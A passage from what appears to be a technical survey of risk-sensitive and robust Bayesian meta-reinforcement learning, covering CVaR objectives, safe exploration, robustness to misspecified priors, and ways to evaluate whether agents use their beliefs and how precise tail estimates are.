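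Under a simpler rule that follows from the same idea, an agent can switch to maximising its mean return when even the worst result would keep the trial's total at or above VaR. In the example, VaR is 0, so the agent can take the coin flip for 10 or 60 but not one for −10 or 60, which would lower CVaR from 0 to −10.

The published repair assumes a known MDP. The doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) presents it separately from the BAMDP method and classes both as suitable for small, discrete problems. A BAMDP has known dynamics, so a designer could in principle apply the repair to one, but the number of states would grow just as quickly. The repair also starts from Chow and colleagues' game, so the planner may not find the true optimal CVaR.

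### Limiting risk instead of maximising the tail

A designer who knows how much risk is acceptable can set it as a constraint and maximise the average return within that limit. In example A, with ten steps and $\alpha = 0.7$, a tail optimiser never tries the risky action, because trying it lowers CVaR from 10 to 8. An agent that only has to keep its CVaR at 8 or above does try it, and its mean return rises from 10 to 14.6. The required minimum must be achievable, though, and no policy in this example reaches a CVaR of 11.

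*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) applies a CVaR constraint to a separate measure of safety. In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a box into a narrow slot. The slot's position is the hidden task, and camera images give only a rough idea of it. The controller represents its belief as weighted samples, or particles, and updates the weights with each new image.

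At every step, the controller generates 64 candidate movement sequences and simulates each of them for 16 particles, looking 0.6 seconds ahead. For each simulation it records the cost $J$ and the safety margin $M$, which is negative if the box comes too close to an obstacle or a force exceeds its limit at any moment. The exact problem is

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}[J] + \lambda\, \mathrm{CVaR}(J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}(-M) \le 0,$$

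where CVaR here is the mean of the highest values, since high values of $J$ and $-M$ are bad. The controller averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with better scores, and carries out the first movement. It then solves the problem again with the updated belief.

If the constraint holds on average over the worst 5% of the distribution, the robot stays safe over the planned horizon with probability at least 0.95. The mean violation in that tail is at most zero, so the mildest outcome in it must be safe, as must every outcome outside it. Over $T$ successive solutions, the lower bound on the probability that all the planned horizons are safe falls to $1 - 0.05T$. It reaches zero after 20 solutions, which is one second of control at the intended rate. The true probability may be much higher, because successive horizons overlap.

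These guarantees apply to the exact problem and assume the belief and model are correct. The actual controller only adds a large penalty to candidates that violate the constraint, and it estimates the tail from very few particles. With 16 particles, the worst 5% is a single particle. If dangerous slot positions have a total probability of 5%, 16 independent samples miss all of them 44% of the time.

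Enwerem and colleagues ran 11 trials per setting. With the constraint on the worst half of outcomes, the robot succeeded in 55% of trials and made unwanted contact in 27%. With the constraint on the worst 5%, it succeeded in 82%, a gain of three trials, and made no unwanted contact. A baseline that planned for the average slot position succeeded in 50%, but it also lacked both CVaR terms, so the comparison does not show which part of the method helped. The lowest margin was −23.4 mm even in the two cautious settings without contact, which suggests that the margin is an imprecise measure of collisions. Each control step took about 1.2 seconds to compute, roughly 24 times too long for real-time control.

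This controller updates its belief from camera images, but not within its planning simulations, each of which draws particles from the current belief and follows a fixed sequence of movements. The initial uncertainty about the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm, while the clearance on each side is 8.75 mm. A robot that aimed for the estimated centre would be off by more than the clearance about 47% of the time, so it needs better information before it can insert the box safely. The belief narrows anyway if images keep arriving, but if the robot had to move its arm for a better view, its simulations would not count the better view as a benefit.

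### Estimating safety from the state and the belief

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, include learning in the safety calculation itself. Their safety value is the highest probability of never entering an unsafe state, given the current state, belief and action. It satisfies

$$Q_h(s,b,a) = g(s)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_h(s', b', a')\Big],$$

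where $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, and $b'$ is the belief after the next observation. "Reachability" in the title refers to whether the agent can reach an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot has to go left or right, and one way is unsafe, with each equally likely to be the unsafe one. Going immediately has a safety value of 0.5. If the robot can first look without risk to see which way is safe, looking has a safety value of 1. A planner that held the belief fixed would give both looking and going immediately a value of 0.5. The safety value can therefore lead an agent to gather information that makes later actions safer. The agent can also explore to increase its reward, as long as its safety value stays above a chosen level $1-\delta$.

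This constraint averages over tasks, so it can still allow the agent to fail with certainty in a rare task. If $\delta = 0.05$ and a task has probability 0.04, the agent may take an action that always leads to an unsafe state in that task, provided the action is safe in every other task. The constraint also does not depend on how severe a violation is, unlike the CVaR constraint on the safety margin.

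To make the value easier to learn, Li and colleagues use a discounted version with a factor $\gamma_h$ below 1. It equals the probability of staying safe throughout a trial that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. They prove that repeated Bellman updates converge to this discounted value, and that for any fixed policy it approaches the original safety probability as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1. But discounting can understate risk that accumulates slowly. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a policy with a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step has a discounted safety value of 0.91, although it is certain to violate the constraint eventually.

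The ISDAC algorithm trains one policy for reward and another for safety, each with its own critic. If the safety critic scores the reward policy's action below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the safety policy's action instead. This reduces risk but does not guarantee safety, because the critic's estimate can be wrong and the replacement action may also be unsafe.

ISDAC also departs from the theory in how it handles the belief. Its encoder, based on PEARL's, produces a Gaussian distribution over a latent task variable, but the critics and policies receive only one sample from it. The critic uses the same sample to value the next state, as if the agent would learn nothing from the next observation. When the belief is wide, relying on one sample can make the agent act as if it were more certain about the task than it is. In the left-or-right example, the agent may draw a sample in which left is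 safe and go left without looking.

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two half-cheetah problems with three random seeds. In the first, the cheetah had to run as fast as possible forwards or backwards without exceeding a speed of 6. In the second, it had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. They measured performance on the second problem with 30 new targets. PEARL earned high returns but often broke the limits. A version of PEARL that constrained the expected number of violations had fewer of them, though still well above zero. ISDAC had almost no violations and kept competitive returns. When the target speed was within the limit, ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL.

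The cheetah had to infer its task to earn reward, but not to stay safe. The speed limit was the same for every task within each problem, so a policy that kept the cheetah slow would have met it whatever the agent believed about its task. The experiments therefore do not test whether an agent can learn about a hazard before it gets too close. Testing this would require tasks with different hazards and a safe way for the agent to find out which one it faces.

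## Guarding against a wrong prior over tasks

Most of the methods so far take the prior over tasks as given. RoML, for instance, assumes that the designer knows the task distribution. If the prior gives the real task little or no weight, an agent can update its belief correctly and still become confident in the wrong task. A tail objective calculated from this belief may then give the real danger too little weight to change the agent's behavior.

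### When the prior almost rules out the real task

A car drives on a road that may be dry, wet or icy. The designer gives dry and wet roads a prior probability of 0.4995 each and ice only 0.001, but today the road is icy. Each time the car brakes, it slides with probability 0.1 on a dry road, 0.4 on a wet one and 0.8 on ice. The car brakes three times and slides every time, so

$$P(\text{ice} \mid \text{3 slides}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8^3}{0.4995 \times 0.1^3 + 0.4995 \times 0.4^3 + 0.001 \times 0.8^3} \approx 0.016.$$

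The agent is now 97% sure that the road is wet. If it had started with equal priors, the same three slides would have made it 89% sure that the road was icy.

Suppose driving fast returns 10 on a dry road, 6 on a wet one and −10 on ice, while driving slowly returns 3 on any road. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of the belief contains all the probability of ice and about 9% of the probability of a wet road, which gives driving fast a CVaR of about 3.5. This is higher than the 3 from driving slowly, so the cautious agent drives fast and gets −10 on ice.

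Further braking would eventually correct the belief. Each slide doubles the odds of ice against a wet road, and each time the car brakes without sliding, those odds are divided by three. On an icy road, the car typically has to brake about 19 times before ice becomes more likely than a wet road, and it may crash before then.

A smaller $\alpha$ can also help, because CVaR multiplies a task's probability by up to $1/\alpha$. After three slides, the agent slows down if $\alpha$ is below about 0.08, but before the first slide $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.005. If the prior probability of ice were zero, neither a smaller $\alpha$ nor more evidence would help, since both only multiply the prior. A learned encoder has a less visible version of this problem, because its training does not determine what it outputs for a kind of task it has never seen.

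### Searching where the prior has little weight

A narrow prior also harms exploration. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to search efficiently for goals inside a training region. When the goals lie slightly outside that region, the agent searches badly and fails to adapt.

They analyse a simplified search in which the agent ends each episode at a place drawn from a fixed distribution $\pi$ and repeats this until it finds the goal. Finding goal $g$ takes $1/\pi(g)$ episodes on average. If the goals have distribution $q$, the best search distribution is proportional to $\sqrt{q(g)}$.

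For example, suppose 10 familiar goals share a prior probability of 0.999 and 90 unfamiliar goals share the remaining 0.001. An agent can prepare for a wrong prior by planning for the worst distribution that can be reached by moving at most $\varepsilon$ of the prior's probability to other goals. The table gives the average number of episodes the agent needs.

| $\varepsilon$ | Familiar goal | Unfamiliar goal | All goals, prior correct | All goals, 0.1 of the probability moved to unfamiliar ones |
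|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1,038 | 12 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 374 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 180 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Preparing for a shift of 0.1 adds about eight episodes if the prior is correct and saves about 79 if the shift happens. Preparing for every goal equally takes 100 episodes in both cases, which is hardly better under the shift than trusting the prior. If the unfamiliar goals had zero prior probability, an agent that trusted the prior would never find them.

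The general form of this objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, w)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p \,\|\, q) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the training distribution and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ form a ball around $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is its radius.

Using regret (the loss compared with the best policy for the task) instead of return changes how the agent explores. In example A, the agent can try a risky action or keep to a safe one for ten steps. Never trying the risky action has a regret of 20 in the good task and 0 in the bad one, while trying it once has a regret of 0 in the good task and 2 in the bad one. With a prior of 0.3 on the good task, an agent that minimises worst-case regret therefore tries the risky action whatever the radius. An agent that maximises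 worst-case return stops trying it once the adversary can lower the good task's probability below 1/11. Ajay and colleagues accordingly describe their objective as leading an agent to explore more broadly, not to act more conservatively.

### Choosing the radius at test time

The designer rarely knows how far the real tasks will differ from the training tasks. Ajay and colleagues show that in their search problem, the cost of a wrong radius grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the radius and the true shift, whichever of the two is larger. Their method, DiAMetR, therefore trains several agents with different radii and chooses between them at test time. It has four steps:

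1. Train an RL² agent on the original tasks and store its experience.
2. Learn a latent description of the tasks from this experience, with a decoder that predicts rewards or dynamics, much as VariBAD does.
3. For each larger radius, train another agent against an adversary that changes the distribution of the latent variable to lower the agent's return. A penalty keeps the change within the radius.
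4. At test time, treat the agents as options in a bandit problem. Choose one for each trial by Thompson sampling and update the estimate of its average return afterwards.

In the third step, the adversary minimises return, although the theory uses regret. The two objectives mostly agree in problems like the paper's navigation tests, where the reward for reaching a target is the same wherever the target is. In other problems, the adversary could waste its budget on tasks where no policy does well.

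The latent prior is Gaussian and gives every latent value some probability, so the adversary can propose tasks absent from training. Whether these tasks are realistic depends on the decoder. For navigation, Ajay and colleagues used a decoder that assumes each task has a single target and that the reward falls with distance from it. A standard decoder without this structure gave worse results. The designer must therefore know how the new tasks might differ from the training tasks.

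In the main experiments, a four-legged robot searched for a target, a simpler robot moved through wind, and robot arms had to find an object or push a block. For the four-legged robot, training targets lay up to 0.5 units from the start and test targets up to 0.7. Over four random seeds, DiAMetR matched or beat RL², VariBAD and HyperX, and its lead grew as the test tasks differed more from the training tasks. HyperX's exploration bonuses did not solve the problem of this mismatch, because they were still used to improve returns on the training tasks.

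Performance depended on more than the size of the ball. In one variation, each agent trained on a separate ring of targets. This variation worked almost perfectly when the test targets also lay in one of those rings, but did no better than plain RL² when they covered a whole disc.

DiAMetR used 250 trials from the new task distribution to choose an agent, which meant 30,000 steps for a simple point robot. Ajay and colleagues fine-tuned the other methods on the same number of trials, but this barely changed their performance. Running that many trials could be practical for a warehouse robot that then faced thousands of similar tasks, but not for a system with only one chance. The selection also requires running agents that turn out to be unsuitable.

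### An adversary that changes the belief

A different proposal from the same year protects the agent within a single trial. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, sort the tasks into groups $z$ and keep a belief over the groups. Bayes' rule updates this belief after each observation, and an adversary may then change the probability of each group by at most $\xi$:

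$$V(s,b) = \max_\pi \min_{\hat b:\, |\hat b(z) - b(z)| \le \xi} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat b,\; w \sim \mu_z,\; a \sim \pi}\big[r + \gamma V(s', b')\big].$$

Here $\mu_z$ is the fixed mix of tasks within group $z$, and $b'$ is the ordinary Bayesian update of $b$.

This adversary adds probability instead of multiplying it, so it can give substantial weight to a group that is almost impossible under the agent's belief. For example, if dry, wet and icy roads are three groups and $\xi = 0.2$, then after three slides the adversary can raise the probability of ice from 0.016 to 0.216. Driving fast is then worth about 2.6, less than the 3 from driving slowly, so the agent slows down. The adversary can even raise a group's probability from zero to 0.2, if the designer listed that group.

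The drawback is that $\xi$ stays fixed however much the agent learns. If the road is only wet and the agent has become certain of this, the adversary still gives ice a probability of 0.2. Driving fast is then worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so the agent drives slowly for the rest of the trial and gets 3 instead of 6.

Xu and colleagues group tasks to limit this kind of excessive caution. They give the example of an autonomous car that always assumes other drivers are aggressive, so it waits for an empty road and blocks traffic. Suppose four equally likely tasks are split into two groups, with returns of 10 and 0 in one group and 9 and 1 in the other. Both groups average 5, so shifting belief between them leaves the overall average at 5. An adversary that could change each task's probability by 0.2 would lower it to 1.4.

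For the same $\xi$, the worst-case value is provably never lower with groups than without them. But any increase comes from limiting what the adversary can do, and the agent has no protection if the mix of tasks within a group is wrong. The grouping therefore has to separate tasks that require different behaviour.

Xu and colleagues added errors to the belief updates in three environments, with five runs of each: a lunar lander whose engine controls might be reversed, a half-cheetah with one of six joints disabled, and a football attack with different types of player. The group-level agent was consistently more robust to these errors than the alternatives in football and half-cheetah, but the lunar lander results were mixed. On half-cheetah, raising $\xi$ to 0.2 improved robustness, but values of at least 0.25 easily made training unstable. The results are evidence of protection against faulty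 inference, but they don't show how well the agent handles unfamiliar tasks because all the test tasks came from the training distribution.

### Sets that shrink with evidence

A more recent approach makes the size of the set depend on the amount of data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) combines CVaR with credal sets, which contain all the probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence. The argument starts from the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary reweights a single estimated distribution. If the estimate is wrong, the adversary may not be able to produce the true distribution by reweighting it.

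To build the set, they compare how well each candidate distribution $p$ explains the data with how well the best-fitting one, $\hat p$, does. The set keeps every $p$ that makes the data at least $c$ times as likely as $\hat p$ does. With $n$ observations, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\ln(1/c)}{n},$$

so the ball shrinks as $n$ grows. The agent then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below a threshold $z$, under whichever distribution in the set makes that shortfall largest:

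$$\min_a \max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\max(z - Z, 0) \mid a\big].$$

Löhr and colleagues tested this rule on a car that plans a route from a fixed dataset. A shortcut through three hazardous cells has a higher expected reward than a safe detour, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives through it. If the cells are equally dangerous and independent, each causes a crash about 10% of the time. With five observations of each cell, the dataset has a 21% chance of containing no crashes.

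In that case, the estimated crash probability is zero. Multiplying zero by $1/\alpha$ still gives zero, so an agent that optimises CVaR with this estimate gives crashes no weight and takes the shortcut. The credal set, however, includes every crash probability up to $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$ when $c = 0.05$ and the agent has $k$ crash-free observations of a cell.

| Crash-free observations per cell | Estimated crash probability | Highest plausible value, one cell | Highest plausible value, whole shortcut |
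|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

In the experiment, the agent with a credal set never crashed, however few observations it had. The agent with the same tail objective but a point estimate was unsafe until the dataset contained enough observations of the hazard. An agent that maximised expected reward always took the shortcut. The two cautious agents differ only in whether they use a credal set or a point estimate, so comparing them is a fair test of the credal set. However, the detour was always the right choice for a cautious agent, so an agent that always avoided the hazardous cells would have done just as well. A harder test would include cells that look hazardous but turn out to be safe.

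A designer can apply the same principle to a belief over tasks by keeping a set of priors and updating each one. Suppose the prior probability of ice could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, with the rest split equally between dry and wet. After three slides, the posterior probability of ice ranges from 0.016 to 0.64, and an agent that plans for the higher value drives slowly. If the road is wet and the car slides 12 of the 30 times it brakes, even the highest posterior probability of ice falls to about two in a million. The agent can then drive fast, which the fixed $\xi$ prevented. But the set must include at least one prior that assigns the real task a nonzero probability.

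### Adaptive cancer therapy with a hidden patient context

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies these ideas to metastatic prostate cancer, using a simulator in which drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells compete. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones free to grow. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that enough sensitive cells survive to hold the resistant ones back.

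Here each task is a patient, and the agent doesn't know the initial numbers of both kinds of cell, the strength of the competition or the growth rate. It observes only prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of the total tumour burden, and decides each month whether to give the drug. Its policy is a recurrent network that reads the history of measurements and treatments, so its memory takes the place of an explicit belief, as in RL².

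Xie and colleagues consider two sources of error besides the differences between patients. PSA readings may be wrong by up to about 20%, and the competition and growth parameters may differ from their estimates, which come from only 32 patients. To handle the second source, they train against an adversary with 32 variants of these parameters. Each month, the adversary picks the variant with probability $\rho$; otherwise, the variant is chosen at random. The hidden parameters can therefore change during treatment, which is a harder problem than a wrong prior over fixed tasks.

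The table gives the average number of months before the tumour exceeds its original size by 20%, in simulations that end after 65 months. AT50, a rule from a clinical trial, pauses treatment when PSA falls below half its original value and resumes it when PSA returns to its original value. "Standard" is an agent trained without errors or an adversary, and "robust" is one trained at $\rho = 0.25$.

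| Condition | AT50, virtual | Standard, virtual | Robust, virtual | AT50, fitted | Standard, fitted | Robust, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as estimated | 29.6 | 50.4 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 | 46.0 |
| Adversary, $\rho = 0.25$ | 17.9 | 39.1 | 46.6 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 43.3 |
| Adversary, $\rho = 1$ | 11.7 | 17.5 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 20.8 |
| Errors in PSA | 16.5 | 33.0 | 38.7 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 31.9 |

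The virtual patients are 1,000 simulated variations on the 32 real ones. The fitted patients are simulations of those 32, with initial tumour compositions estimated from clinical records. The table's results for the fitted patients come from agents trained on a broad synthetic population, which Xie and colleagues built without using the 32 patients. These agents did about as well as agents trained on variations of the real patients, with differences of at most 1.63 months when the model was correct. A broader prior is therefore a simple first defence if a simulator can easily generate varied tasks.

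The robust agent also caused less harm, which Xie and colleagues define as progression more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment. Against the strongest adversary, the standard agent harmed 29% of virtual patients and the robust agent less than 1%. But training against one source of error only partly protected against the other. With errors in PSA, an agent trained on such errors reached 44.5 months on virtual patients, compared with 38.7 for the robust agent.

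All of this evidence comes from simulation, and training and testing use the same equations. The comparison with AT50 also depends on counting growth during treatment breaks as progression. When Xie and colleagues counted only growth under treatment, AT50 reached 52.6 months and reinforcement learning 53.8. The study does not separate the effect of the adversary from that of monthly variation, because it includes no agent trained with random variants alone.

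### What a larger set costs

The main objection to all these methods is that an agent prepared for more possibilities does worse when the prior is right. How much worse varies widely between problems. In the therapy study, robust training lowered the average on virtual patients by 1.6 to 2.2 months out of 50 when the model was correct. Larger training values of $\rho$ were better for larger shifts, but the choice among the three values tested never made a difference of more than about two months. In DiAMetR's navigation tasks, by contrast, the agent trained with the largest set did noticeably worse when the shift was small, because it had to search a much larger area.

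A larger set can also suppress exploration. In example B, the agent can give up 7 units of reward for a test that shows which of two options returns 10 and which returns −10. If the adversary can change only the prior, testing first always returns 3. Under Xu and colleagues' adversary with $\xi = 0.2$, the agent gives the test result only a 0.8 probability of being right. Choosing the option the test favors is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so testing first is worth −1. Choosing without the test is worth 0, because the adversary lowers the likelier option's probability from 0.7 to 0.5. The agent therefore skips the test, even though it would have protected the agent.

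Choosing the radius at test time avoids using a larger set than necessary, but only after enough trials to compare the agents. Letting the set shrink with data works within a single trial, provided that the agent keeps receiving relevant data. The icy-road agent does, because it still has to brake when driving slowly. So does the therapy agent, which gets a PSA reading every month whether or not it gives the drug. A car that takes the detour gets no data about the hazardous cells. Without observations from another source, its set would stay wide and it would keep taking the detour.

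## Testing whether the agent explores and whether it is robust

A car that always takes the detour may be avoiding a real hazard, or it may never have learned to explore. Its average return doesn't show which. A designer needs to test how the agent behaves within a task and how it would behave if its belief or the payoffs were different.

### Return by episode

The simplest test of exploration is to measure the return in each episode of a trial, averaged over many test tasks, and compare it with the return of an agent that knows the task. In example C, a known site always gives a reward of 4, and a new site gives 10 in a quarter of tasks and 0 in the rest.

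| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Tries the new site first | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Never explores | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The exploring agent starts lowest but matches the agent that knows the task by the second episode, while the agent that never explores stays 1.5 behind throughout. A rising curve does not show that an agent explores well, because an agent that picked its first site at random and remembered the result would also improve, from 3.25 to at least 4.75. Even the best policy for three episodes earns 3 less in total than the agent that knows the task, so a gap alone is not evidence of bad exploration. The designer needs the exact Bayes-optimal policy to find out how much of a gap is avoidable.

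### Comparison with the exact optimum

That policy is computable in small problems, such as the grid search on which Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used bandit problems with two arms and 20 steps. Their exact agent followed Gittins indices. A Gittins index is a number for each arm that combines its expected payoff with the value of learning more about it, and the agent plays the arm with the higher index. (The rule is strictly optimal only for discounted problems that never end, so it may fall slightly short of the optimum over 20 steps.)

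The comparison used rewards instead of actions because two optimal agents can choose different arms when the arms are equally good. Across ten training runs per problem, recurrent networks trained on the return earned rewards virtually indistinguishable from those of the exact agent.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the agents remember. For arms that either give a reward or don't, the exact agent needs only the number of successes and failures on each arm. They trained one network to translate the recurrent agent's memory into the exact agent's state and another to translate in the opposite direction, then checked whether each agent, starting from a translated state, acted as the other did. The exact agent reproduced the recurrent agent's behaviour well, but the recurrent agent reproduced the exact agent's behaviour less accurately. They attribute this to the recurrent agent storing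 more than it needs, for example by distinguishing success–failure–success from failure–success–success.

In the bandit problems, an untrained network's memory was often about as easy to translate into a belief as a trained network's. A large random network tends to reach a different memory state for every history, so its memory contains the information whether or not the agent uses it. Decoding a belief from an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the belief guides its actions.

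### Changing the belief

A more direct test is to change only the belief. The designer can freeze it, reset it to the prior partway through a trial, or replace it with a false one. The table shows what should happen in example C if the agent follows its belief and has three episodes.

| Intervention | Expected total return |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Reset to the prior after episode 1 | 10.5 |
| Frozen at the prior throughout | 9 or 10.5, depending on how the agent breaks a tie |
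| Reversed after episode 1 and then held | 4.5 |

With the reversed belief, the agent leaves the new site when it gives a reward of 10 and goes back to it when it gives none, so the agent's average reward in each later episode is 1. If the return barely changes under any of these interventions, the agent is not using its belief, however accurate that belief is.

The false belief should come from a real trial in another task. An invented vector may be unlike any the policy received in training, and odd behaviour would then prove little. For an agent without an explicit belief, such as RL², the designer can transplant the whole memory from another trial. The two trials should match in position and time left, because the memory may also contain that information. As a control, the designer can transplant a memory from a trial with equivalent evidence, which should not change the agent's behaviour.

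### Checking stated uncertainty against outcomes

An agent can follow its belief faithfully even when the belief is wrong. A belief is calibrated if events with a predicted probability of p happen a fraction p of the time. To check this, the designer groups predictions from many test trials by probability and counts how often the predictions in each group came true. For example, after one on-time trip through the centre, the taxi should assign a probability of 0.46 to the day being clear. Among 1,000 days that begin with such a trip, about 460 should be clear, with a standard error of 16.

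Calibration alone doesn't show that the agent has learned anything, because a taxi that always answered 0.3, the prior, would be perfectly calibrated. The average log-probability given to the true task does measure learning. After one trip through the centre, it is −0.61 for the taxi that always answers 0.3 and −0.54 for one that updates correctly.

For a tail objective, the low probabilities matter most. Earlier, an overconfident encoder gave a task a probability of 0.01 when the correct value was 0.125. In 200 such histories, the designer would expect the task to occur twice, but it would occur about 25 times. The check should also cover early and late steps separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the steps are combined. With VariBAD, the check should use the decoder's predictions, because they can be compared with observed outcomes and the latent variable can't.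 For a continuous quantity such as a target speed, 90% intervals should contain the true value in 90% of tasks.

### Do in-context agents sample from a posterior?

Some agents have no explicit belief to calibrate. For example, in-context reinforcement learning uses a transformer with fixed parameters, which adapts to a new task by reading its history in that task. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT; Lee and colleagues, 2023) learns to predict the best action for a task from past experience in that task. The ideal prediction is the posterior probability that each action is best, so an agent that samples its actions from that prediction performs posterior sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether trained models do this.

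The experiments tested DPT and two variants. DPT′ also predicts the reward of the best action, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. The problems were bandits with Gaussian rewards, success-or-failure rewards, or rewards that depend linearly on known features of each arm. All the models were small four-layer transformers.

The tests check two properties that every posterior sampler must have in these problems:

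1. **Equivalent histories give the same action probabilities.** In the first two kinds of bandit, only the number of pulls and total reward of each arm should matter. Chen and colleagues sorted each history by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with noisy ones that had the same average.
2. **Action probabilities do not drift on average.** If the model imagines its own future actions and rewards, its later action probabilities should average out to its current ones. The taxi's belief behaved this way earlier, when its two possible posteriors averaged to the prior.

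All three models failed every test of the first property. DPT′ also failed every test of the second, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. Yet GDPT's losses in the Gaussian bandits were close to those of Thompson sampling. Making DPT and DPT′ insensitive to order necessarily removed the effect of sorting, but the other failures remained.

The results are good evidence that these models are not exact posterior samplers, but weaker evidence of how far off they are. Each test used 5,000 samples, so even a small deviation could be detected. If the differences in an action's probability had a standard deviation of 0.05, an average shift of half a percentage point would be seven standard errors from zero. The replacement rewards also varied roughly twice as much as those in training, so the models may have been reacting to unfamiliar input.

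The drift test also seems unfair to DPT′. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, and arm B always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. A perfect DPT′ gives each arm a probability of 0.5. But it has learned the rewards of arms that were best, so whenever it simulates choosing B, it generates a reward of 1 and then gives B a probability of 1. Simulating A leaves B's probability at 0.5, so the average rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and DPT′ fails the test. GDPT learns from the rewards that followed actual choices, so its failures are more informative.

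If an agent has no explicit belief, good returns therefore do not justify reading its action probabilities as a posterior. A designer who needs to know the tail of the distribution over tasks should train a separate belief network and check its calibration. Passing the two tests is not enough, because an agent with a badly wrong prior can pass both by updating that prior correctly.

An agent trained for the highest return shouldn't be a posterior sampler. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al., 2019) gives separate training procedures for Thompson samplers and Bayes-optimal agents. With three trips to make, the Bayes-optimal taxi always takes the centre on the first trip and takes it with probability 0.52 on the second. Its action probabilities drift even though its belief is correct, so the drift test should use its predictions about the task instead. The test with equivalent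 histories applies to both kinds of agent, as long as the time left is the same.

### How precise is a tail score?

To judge robustness, a designer should report both mean return and CVaR, because one can improve while the other gets worse, as in some of RoML's results. The designer should test the agent on many new tasks drawn from the training distribution, because few of them fall in the tail. With 1,000 test tasks, the tail contains only 50 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 10 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

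Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, derived a large-sample formula for the error. (CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is an insurance term for the mean of the worst losses.) For a return with $\alpha$-quantile $q$, tail mean $C$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{tail}}$ within the tail, the estimate from $n$ independent test tasks has

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tail}} + (1-\alpha)(q - C)^2}{\alpha n}.$$

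One derivation starts from the shortfall $Y = \max(q - Z, 0)$, since CVaR equals $q - \mathbb{E}[Y]/\alpha$. The mean of $Y$ is $\alpha(q-C)$ and the mean of $Y^2$ is $\alpha[\sigma^2_{\text{tail}} + (q-C)^2]$, so the variance of $Y$ is $\alpha[\sigma^2_{\text{tail}} + (1-\alpha)(q-C)^2]$. Dividing by $\alpha^2 n$ gives the formula. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) uses the same shortfall variance, written for losses.

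The second term accounts for having to estimate where the tail begins. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) warns that treating this quantile as known understates the error. The table assumes 1,000 test tasks whose expected returns are known exactly and follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20.

| $\alpha$ | Tasks in the tail | True CVaR | Standard error |
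|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 1,000 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 72.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 58.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 46.7 | 2.9 |

At $\alpha = 0.05$, leaving out the second term would give 1.05 instead of 1.56. Matching the precision of the mean would take about 6,100 tasks at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 21,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

*Estimating conditional tail expectation with actuarial applications in view* (Brazauskas, Jones and colleagues, 2008) shows that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if returns have finite variance and their distribution has no jump at the quantile. The second condition can fail when many tasks have the same failure score. The paper also describes a bootstrap, which resamples the test results with replacement to estimate the error. Neither the normal approximation nor the bootstrap can account for a rare kind of task that never appeared in the test.

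Small samples also make an agent look safer than it is. *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* proves that no unbiased estimator exists without assumptions about the distribution, and that the usual estimator understates tail losses. With 20 tasks and $\alpha = 0.05$, the tail is the single worst result. In the example above, that result averages 62.7, while the true CVaR is 58.7.

### Luck, tasks and training runs

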